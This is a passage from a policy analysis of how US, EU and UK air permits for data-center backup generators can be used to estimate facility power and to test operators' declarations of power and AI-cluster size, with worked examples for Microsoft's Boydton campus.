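Section 114(c) of the Clean Air Act protects trade secrets in the information EPA collects, unless they are "emission data". The definition, reprinted in EPA (2025), covers information needed to determine the amount and other characteristics of the pollution a source emitted or was authorized to emit. To the extent necessary, that includes "a description of the manner or rate of operation of the source".

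A 1991 notice in the same document lists types of data that EPA always treats as emission data. Two of them resemble an engine rating: "Boiler or process design capacity" and "Hourly maximum design rate" (the greatest operating rate expected in an hour).

The case for disclosure is that agencies calculate a generator's emissions from its size, so the public can't check the calculation without the rating. Companies have three possible replies:

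- If the permit already gives pounds per hour and tons per year, the rating isn't "necessary" to determine the emissions.
- EPA's example of design capacity is the heat in a boiler's fuel, not a generator's electrical output.
- The 1991 notice covers data submitted to EPA, while most generator applications go to state agencies, which apply their own confidentiality rules.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the 1991 list includes emission rates and design capacity as separate items, and EPA would have had no reason to list both if one made the other unnecessary. The third is stronger because it leaves the decision to the states. Horsepower is probably easier to classify as emission data than kilowatts, since emission standards for these engines are commonly set per horsepower-hour. Horsepower would also be nearly as useful to an outsider. At Boydton, multiplying engine power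 by 0.92 gives almost exactly the electrical capacity.

A company that claims confidentiality may also have to justify it. When EPA reviews such a claim, it asks to what extent the company has already disclosed the information and what competitive harm its release would cause. Google would have more difficulty showing harm because its files in Nebraska and Indiana are public, though it could argue that each site's equipment is a separate secret.

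West Virginia has ruled on a similar dispute. In March 2025, Fundamental Data LLC applied to build a gas turbine plant, the Ridgeline Facility, near the town of Thomas. West Virginia DEP's *Air Quality Permit Notice* (2025) gives the plant's annual emissions, including 99.35 tons of nitrogen oxides. But the public version of the application omitted information on "facility configuration" and technical matters, according to a DEP presentation.

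The agency at first doubted the claim, telling the company in April 2025 that the material "may not qualify" as confidential because it seemed to be information about the types and amounts of pollutants discharged, which the state's rules exclude from protection. The company argued in a reply filed with West Virginia DEP that the text of the rule, which covers data "necessary to determine" an emission, did not support that reading.

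The agency accepted the redactions and issued the permit on August 15, 2025. Three groups appealed, objecting that the agency had wrongly withheld critical information (West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, *Notice of Appeal*, 2025). After a two-day hearing in December, the state's Air Quality Board rejected the argument that the redactions were unlawful, according to Mountain Media News. Schulz, of West Virginia Public Broadcasting, reports that the board denied all but one of the groups' objections.

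The West Virginia Code's *Records, reports, data or information; confidentiality* has much the same wording as the federal law. But the ruling doesn't bind other states, and a board elsewhere could interpret similar language the opposite way. The published total also gives little idea of Ridgeline's size. Vantage's VA2 in Virginia has 132 MW of turbines and 42 diesels under a 95-ton limit, but a plant with different exhaust controls could be much larger or smaller at the same tonnage.

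### Estimating a redacted rating

A permit with a redacted rating may still give hourly fuel use. A large diesel generator produces about 14 kWh of electricity per gallon at full load, so:

rating in kW ≈ gallons per hour × 14

The same arithmetic gave about 2.7 MW for the most common generator at Google's Omaha site. If Google installed that model in The Dalles, multiplying 2.7 MW by the number of generators visible in satellite images would recover much of what Oregon withheld. If Fort Wayne's 175 generators are also that model, their combined capacity would be about 470 MW.

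An hourly emission limit can also be converted, but only if the engine's emission rate is known:

rating in MW ≈ pounds of nitrogen oxides per hour ÷ pounds per MWh

Silver Slate, which applied for a permit for several data centers in Nevada, gives a maximum rate of 71.0 pounds an hour, apparently for one generator.

| Assumed emission rate | Pounds per MWh | Estimated rating (MW) |
|---|---|---|
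| DEQ's Tier 2 figure | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Boydton's 2,500 kWe Caterpillar | 20.4 | 3.5 |
| DEQ's Tier 4 figure | 1.8 | 39 |

The last result is far too large for a single diesel generator, so this generator is probably a Tier 2 machine of 3.5 to 3.9 MW. If the 71.0 pounds covers several generators, the calculation gives their combined rating. The emission method is accurate to perhaps 10 or 15% when the engine's tier is known, but can be wrong by a factor of ten otherwise. Fuel use is the better starting point because it depends much less on exhaust controls.

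A permit with redacted ratings and only annual limits may not support any estimate, unless it also gives the permitted hours.

### Engines without permits

DataOne, an AI data center under construction in Vineland, New Jersey, had no air permits for the generators that were powering it in 2026. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reports that the site had 62 gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer. Thermal drone footage taken by Floodlight's reporters showed at least 45 of the generators running.

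New Jersey's environmental agency confirmed that it had issued no permits for power generators at the DataOne site and had no applications under review. Its inspectors noticed the generators on July 29, 2026. Maintenance logs suggest the first ones had started about nine months earlier. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that the company needed a final permit before bringing the generators to the site. The state had not yet decided whether DataOne was in violation. The company didn't answer questions about the generators but said it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements.

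DataOne did apply for other engines. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount* describes a 350 MW site that would produce 85% of its own power, or about 298 MW, with 32 gas engines. Five would be for backup, so the other 27 would each have to supply about 11 MW. State reviewers found deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May 2026. The company now plans 300 MW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that the city ordered a halt because DataOne had allegedly begun work on the fuel cells and a gas tank without approval.

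None of this gives the capacity of the 62 generators on site. They would total 28 MW if they were as small as the 450 kW units planned for Meta's site in El Paso, or 155 MW if they were 2.5 MW each. A thermal image shows which engines are hot, but not their ratings or how much power they are producing.

The permit record left out turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis because the county held that temporary turbines needed no permit. In April 2025, 35 turbines were visible there, more than twice the 15 in the company's pending permit application. By October, the county had approved 15 turbines, but a satellite image showed only 12.

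There seems to be no national count of data centers with unpermitted equipment. Floodlight says it has used thermal imaging to find such equipment at data centers in two states. DataOne and Colossus both used the engines as their main power supply. Unpermitted backup generators would be harder to find with thermal imaging because they are cold most of the time.

### Equipment never built or since removed

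Old permits can make a site look larger than it is, or suggest that a site exists when it has closed or nobody built it. The clearest measured case is Omaha, where Google had permission for 176 large generators but had installed 81. An application is weaker evidence than a permit. Anyone who read DataOne's filing in early 2026 as a record of equipment would have counted about 300 MW of gas engines that the company later dropped.

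A data center's permit may also stay on file for some time after the site closes, because the Virginia State Air Pollution Control Board's rules let an owner restart an idle site without a new construction permit unless the state has formally determined that it shut down. Business Insider's 2025 dataset included a site with no new permit since 1977, which could be an example.

In states that collect emission reports, the reports can help identify permitted sites that have no working generators. Operators normally test their generators every month, so a site with no reported generator emissions for several years probably has none in working order. The reports are less useful for a partly built campus, because a low total could mean fewer generators or shorter tests.

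### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The largest pending change is EPA's proposal to drop the federal minimum requirements for public notice, inspection and comment on minor-source permits. Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*, reports that EPA received more than 4,200 comments by the August 21 deadline and had not finalized the rule as of October 6.

The current requirement for public participation in minor-source permitting dates from 1973. EPA argues that the Clean Air Act requires participation only for major sources, and that meeting air-quality standards doesn't generally require it for minor ones. If a state dropped its current procedures, an outsider might have to know about a project already and file a records request to see the equipment list. Until then, the site would appear to be missing from the permit record.

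A second proposal, from May 2026, would let developers build more of the parts of a project that don't emit pollution before they have an air permit, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). This could delay the permit record, so that satellite images would more often show a data center before any permit did.

A third change affects gas plants that supply a data center without a connection to the public grid. In July 2026, EPA issued guidance that the federal Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to them (EPA 2026). Power plants in that program continuously monitor their emissions and report them to EPA, along with their output and fuel input, and the agency publishes the data. Those reports would have shown how hard an off-grid plant was running, which a permit can't show. The guidance has little bearing on backup diesel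 generators.

Some state and local measures could add to the record. Virginia expects exhaust tests on more generators, which may produce more measurements of electrical output. In April 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) petitioned the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator for tighter limits and more transparency. The Center argues that operators there decide and report for themselves what counts as an emergency, and don't have to disclose publicly why they ran their generators or what the generators emitted. If the regulator published fuel use for each outage, outsiders could estimate the load the generators carried.

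Illinois has required cleaner engines at many new data centers since January 2026, according to ALL4. The requirement affects which generators operators buy, but not whether they must list them.

### The United Kingdom and Ireland

Both countries keep a roughly comparable record for large sites. A data center needs an environmental permit or license if its combustion equipment, including backup generators, has a combined fuel input of 50 MW or more. Regulators publish the files, which generally rate engines by fuel input. At the ratio found in Omaha, about 36% of fuel input becomes electrical output, so the threshold corresponds to about 18 MW of electrical capacity.

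## Testing an operator's declaration against its permit

A permit can test a declaration only if both concern the same quantity. A permit's list of backup generators supports an estimate of facility power. Most declarations that governments require or have proposed concern something else, so an analyst must convert them before comparing them with a permit.

### What operators have to declare

The European Union has a detailed scheme in force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which supplements the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. By May 15 each year, their operators must report to a European database on the previous calendar year. The required figures include:

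- installed IT power, meaning the sum of the nominal ratings of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms
- total energy use, with the energy from backup generators measured separately
- the energy use of the IT equipment
- the redundancy of the electrical system, expressed as N+1, N+2, 2N and so on

The list does not include facility power. An operator that can't determine its installed IT power may instead report its rated IT load, which is the maximum computing load that the building's power and cooling can support. The operator must state which figure it used. Rated load matches a permit much better because developers size generators for the building's design. The operator of a half-filled building could truthfully declare 40 MW of installed IT power and have generators for 80 MW.

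Only the European Commission and national governments can run the comparison with the EU's data. They see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public gets only totals and averages by country.

That will change slightly if a new rating scheme takes effect. The European Commission published it in September 2026 as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes a public label that grades each site's PUE and water use from A to G. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027. A PUE grade would help an outsider convert IT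 power to facility power, but Linklaters lists neither power figure among the label's contents.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) is moving from voluntary pilots to a regular survey of data centers. For the pilots, EIA identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington State and the Northern Virginia area. The initial questions covered whether a site has backup power and what fuel it uses, according to the journalist Laila Kearney. On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 filers (Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026)). The Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) adds that the threshold refers to design capacity and that the survey would start in 2027. Operators will therefore have to work out a design capacity, at least to see whether the survey covers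 them.

EIA last tried a similar survey in 2024, when it used emergency authority to collect data from cryptocurrency miners. It stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive. This time it is following the ordinary public notice and comment procedure, and the comment period ends on January 26, 2027.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires customers requesting a new or larger grid connection for a site of 75 MW or more to give their utility information about on-site backup generators. This is the easiest declaration to test, because an investigator can compare it with a permit generator by generator, without assuming a load ratio. But the requirement covers backup generators only if together they can serve at least half of the site's demand. The 170 MW of diesels at OpenAI's Abilene campus could serve about 14%, so a site like that could fall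 outside the requirement. And where a Texas operator hasn't had to register its generators, there is no public list to compare the declaration with.

Operators would report computing power to a register of large AI clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required owners of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final.

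| Scheme | Threshold | Declared quantity closest to facility power |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of installed IT power | Installed or rated IT power |
| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW of design capacity | Design capacity |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW at one site | Load requested from the utility |
| US cluster reports (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Computing power |

### Which quantities a permit can test

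Facility power is the natural figure to compare. Comparing IT power also requires a peak PUE, and Epoch AI's two default values for peak PUE differ by 17%.

A permit can only set a ceiling on a declared average load, not confirm it, because a site can't draw more on average than its maximum.

The same is true of chips. Epoch AI relates them to power with a short formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

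Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 to cover other IT equipment brings this to about 1.45 kW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a site with 280 MW of facility power has 233 MW for computing, enough for about 160,000 H100s. The same site could instead hold a smaller number of newer, faster chips, or ordinary cloud servers and no AI chips. A permit could therefore show that a declared chip count is higher than the site could power, but not that the count is too low.

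The formula can also be used to estimate the power needed by a cluster just large enough to be reportable. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s, counting 8-bit operations as Epoch AI does. They would need about 73 MW of IT power, or 88 MW of facility power. A cluster of newer chips would need less power to reach the same speed.

Permits identify only the company responsible for the generators, not who uses the computers. Epoch AI finds that the arrangement between a cloud company and the AI company renting its servers is often secret even when everything else about a site is known.

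### A procedure for the comparison

1. Match the boundaries. Find out which buildings the declaration covers, then collect every permit for those buildings. Each data center on a European campus reports separately, while the EIA proposal treats buildings that share power and cooling as one facility. An air agency may draw a third line, based on ownership and distance.
2. Count the generators that exist. Start-up notices and satellite images can show which of the permitted generators the operator has installed.
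3. Remove generators that supply main power, along with diesels that serve only to start a power plant. Form EIA-860, an annual survey that EIA (2025) uses to collect data on existing and planned power plants, may help to identify them.
4. Add up the electrical ratings and multiply by a range of load ratios.
5. Convert the declared figure to facility power, if necessary, and see whether it falls within the range.

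The first step, matching a declaration to its permit, could become harder in Europe. Operators currently report the municipality where a data center is located, but a March draft by the European Commission (2026) would replace this with a statistical region, which usually has at least 150,000 inhabitants. A regulator could probably still make the match because the database would hold the site's name and owner, but a permit filed under a developer's name would be harder to find.

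The declared redundancy can narrow the result of the fourth step. If a European operator reports 2N for its generators, the load should be at most half of their combined rating. N+1 is less informative unless the number of generators in each group is known.

### Three invented declarations for Boydton

Boydton's 408.05 MW is all diesel standby generators, so there is no main-power plant to subtract. The total includes 37.5 MW at the two newest locations that Microsoft may not have built.

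Two ranges of load ratios are available: 0.59 to 0.84 from the California filings, and Business Insider's assumed 0.5 to 0.8.

| Load ratios | All 408.05 MW installed | Without the newest 37.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 to 0.84 | 241–343 MW | 219–311 MW |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 204–326 MW | 185–296 MW |

The California range is the better choice because it comes from actual designs. Its lower end depends on one outlier, Laurelwood. An investigator who wants to avoid false accusations should still include it, because Microsoft could have built with the same surplus of generators.

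Now suppose that Microsoft declared one of three figures as Boydton's facility power. All three are invented.

| Declared facility power | Share of generator capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 25% | Far below both ranges |
| 280 MW | 69% | Within both ranges |
| 450 MW | 110% | Above both ranges, and above the generators' combined rating |

The 100 MW declaration is questionable. At the California ratios, a 100 MW site would have 119 to 169 MW of generators, so Boydton would have at least 239 MW more than expected. The two unconfirmed locations account for less than a sixth of that excess. Even with a complete second set of generators, a 100 MW site would need only half of the permitted capacity.

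The declaration could still be an honest mistake about which quantity to report. Virginia's data centers had a combined peak demand equal to 23% of their permitted generator capacity in 2024, and the same ratio at Boydton would give 94 MW. Someone who entered the site's highest meter reading instead of its design maximum might well write 100. The declaration could also cover only some of the buildings. Without the block labeled BN6–BN13, the permit lists 125 MW of generators, which implies a load of 74 to 105 MW. An investigator could check both possibilities by asking which buildings and which quantity the figure covers.

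A declaration of 280 MW passes the test, but this is weak evidence that the declaration is true. If the real figure were 322 MW, as the median California ratio gives, Microsoft could declare as little as 241 MW and still be within the range. The undeclared 81 MW would be almost enough to power a cluster of H100s at the 10²⁰ threshold, and more than enough for one with newer chips, so the test could miss an entire reportable cluster at a single campus.

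The 280 MW figure could also pass the test even if it is the wrong quantity. If it were IT power, not facility power, the facility would draw 336 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is also within the California range.

The generators total 450 MW, so they couldn't carry the declared load even if all of them ran. A conventional site with that load would have 536 to 763 MW of generators. The most likely innocent explanation is that Microsoft left part of the site without backup, as some developers of AI campuses do. It might also hold a separate permit for newer buildings, or have built new server halls before applying for their generators, which Virginia allows. Adding the 60.5 MW at LYH10, another Microsoft site in the county, would not close the gap. The declared figure might also be the capacity reserved with the utility, which usually includes a margin.

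Virginia DEQ labels the fifteen newest generators "Power Harvesting" without explaining the phrase. It may refer to adding servers that use electrical capacity previously held in reserve. If so, the site's load ratio could rise over time without much change in its generators, and load estimates based on ratios from older designs would be too low.

### How independent the two filings are

The same company supplies the figures in both the declaration and the permit, perhaps from the same engineering drawings, so an error in the drawings could appear in both. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the declaration and a utility's meter readings.

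The permit and the declaration are independent in timing. Microsoft applied for Boydton's generators between 2010 and 2022, before the United States had required anyone to report AI clusters, so nobody at the company could have chosen the generator ratings to support a declaration under a later law. This argument is strong for existing sites, but it does not apply to sites planned after a government announces that it will use permits as a check.

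The penalties also differ. In Virginia, an owner can lose its permit for a knowing misstatement. Knowingly giving false information to a US federal agency is a crime. The EU's 2024 regulation includes no audit, although operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. The Commission's planned 2028 review of the rating scheme may consider partial certification or auditing, according to Linklaters.

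An operator's incentives in its declaration and its permit application are mostly opposed. An operator that wants to hide a cluster, or stay below a reporting threshold, would declare too little power. In its permit application, it has reason to list every generator it might need, including those for later phases. This makes a false declaration easier to notice, because the declared load would look low compared with the permitted generators. But developers who honestly permit generators for future phases produce the same mismatch, so a regulator should expect many false alarms from low declarations.

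There are exceptions. A developer that understated its load to stay under California's 100 MW limit could declare a matching low figure elsewhere. Customers may also overstate their load to a utility to reserve scarce grid capacity.

An operator that wants a better efficiency rating would lower its reported PUE by overstating IT energy or understating total energy. The incentive to do so will grow if the EU adopts minimum performance standards, which the Commission plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). A generator permit is almost useless for detecting this kind of misstatement, because the difference between a PUE of 1.15 and one of 1.3 is 13% of facility power, well inside the range of load ratios.

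### Whether operators could adapt their permits

An operator that knew about the test could make its permits show less generator capacity without lying. It could use batteries instead of generators, or leave its training servers without backup. It could divide a campus among parcels far enough apart to count as separate sources, or put the generators in another company's name. It could ask the state to keep the ratings confidential or, where Texas rules allow, leave the generators unregistered.

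An operator that hides capacity by installing fewer backup generators loses the least if it uses the site for AI training, which tolerates power cuts. AI training is also the activity that regulators would most want a register of clusters to include. A cloud company that promises continuous service would lose much more by hiding capacity this way.

An operator could also get permits for far more generators than it needs at every site. Large mismatches would then look routine, and a regulator would have trouble telling which ones mattered. The extra permits would cost little if the operator never bought the generators, but they would bring tighter limits on running hours.

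Regulators could require operators to list all related permit numbers in the declaration, which would make dividing a campus less useful. They could also archive current permits before announcing the check. If Microsoft later cut Boydton's list from 165 generators to 80, the regulator would have the old list and could check satellite images to see whether the missing generators were still there. Neither measure would work for a new site with backup batteries, because its low generator count would be genuine.

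### How much weight a permit deserves

Permits are worth using mainly because they already exist for most large American data centers, and an outsider can often read them without the operator's cooperation. They list individual generators, which are large and stand outdoors, so an outsider can also count them from above. At a conventional site, the California ratios give a fairly narrow estimate of power capacity. A government could screen hundreds of declarations this way and spend its inspectors' time on the few that don't match their permits.

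Permits may be even more useful for finding operators that file nothing. Business Insider mapped 1,416 data centers from permits, close to the 1,400 filers that EIA expects. The counts may be close only by coincidence, because one filer could report for several sites and EIA's threshold would include many small sites. EIA could compare the two lists by name and address, and ask about any large permitted site that is missing from its own list. This check doesn't require a load ratio and works even where the generators cover only part of the load.

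The best argument against relying on permits is that they fail at the sites that matter most. If Abilene's operator had falsely declared 134 MW, its diesel permit would have appeared to confirm the figure, and about a gigawatt would have gone unreported. The test is getting weaker at the sites a cluster register would need to check, because partial backup is becoming more common at the largest AI data centers.

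Because a site may have backup for only part of its load, a match between the declaration and the permit doesn't prove that the declaration is accurate. This matters less when permits are used for screening, since a huge campus with few generators is easy to recognize from its buildings and cooling equipment. A declaration well below the permit's range is also informative, because partial backup can't explain having more generators than the declared capacity needs. A sensible rule would be to ask for an explanation when the two disagree and to require other evidence for any very large AI site, even when they agree.

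### Meters, grid agreements and inspections

| Record | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator permit | Backup capacity the operator may install | The air agency, usually open to the public | Uncertain relation to load |
| Utility meter | Power drawn from the grid | The utility | Excludes on-site generation and unused capacity |
| Interconnection or service agreement | The most power the utility has agreed to deliver | The utility and grid operator | May include capacity the site never uses |
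| Inspection | Equipment on the site, including chips if inspectors can enter the server halls | The inspecting agency | Needs legal access and skilled staff |

A utility meter is the best evidence of how much power a data center actually draws from the grid. The meter is usually run by the utility rather than the data center's operator, and both have money at stake in its accuracy. A reading can also prove that a declared facility power is too low. If the meter at a site declared as 280 MW recorded a peak of 300 MW, the declaration would be wrong, whatever the permit implied. A low reading proves much less, because data centers often leave much of their capacity unused. If a site has its own power plant, an investigator also needs that plant's output.

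Interconnection agreements are closer to the quantity that a permit can be used to test, because they state a maximum in megawatts and nobody has to assume a load ratio. A customer that pays for reserved capacity has a financial reason not to reserve too much, but customers often want room to grow. Comparing the agreement with the permit would catch some errors in both. At Boydton, an agreement for 330 MW would fit the generators well, and one for 600 MW would suggest partial backup or an expansion.

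Forecasts are much weaker evidence than signed agreements. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who said a procurement planned by the regional grid operator PJM could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities in the region lowered their forecasts for large customers. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department wants a way to track continuously whether large customers' projects enter service or their developers delay, shrink or cancel them. If a developer abandons a campus, both its load forecast and the generator list in its permit could be outdated.

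Better grid records may become available. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register, including in PJM's territory. Congress also passed a bill on December 1, 2026, that would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey. The register would be a stronger check on an operator's declaration than a permit, because the utility would supply the number instead of the operator.

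Of the four, only inspection could test a declared number of chips, and it would require access to the server halls. At Boydton, air inspectors could check the generators' nameplates against the list, but Virginia DEQ's permit gives them no authority to count chips.

After a power cut, they could also estimate the site's load from its fuel use. Each engine at Boydton must have a fuel meter and an hour meter that can't be reset, and staff must log both every day the engine runs. Carrying 280 MW for 24 hours would take about 470,000 gallons, and carrying 100 MW would take 168,000. The logs would easily distinguish a declaration of 280 MW from one of 100 MW, but they would show only the load during that outage, not the most the site was designed to draw.

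A regulator could similarly check the EU's separate figure for energy from backup generators against the operator's fuel deliveries. It would multiply the figure by 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour and allow for changes in the fuel left in the tanks. The figure would be good evidence of load only after a long outage, and only if the operator recorded how long it lasted.
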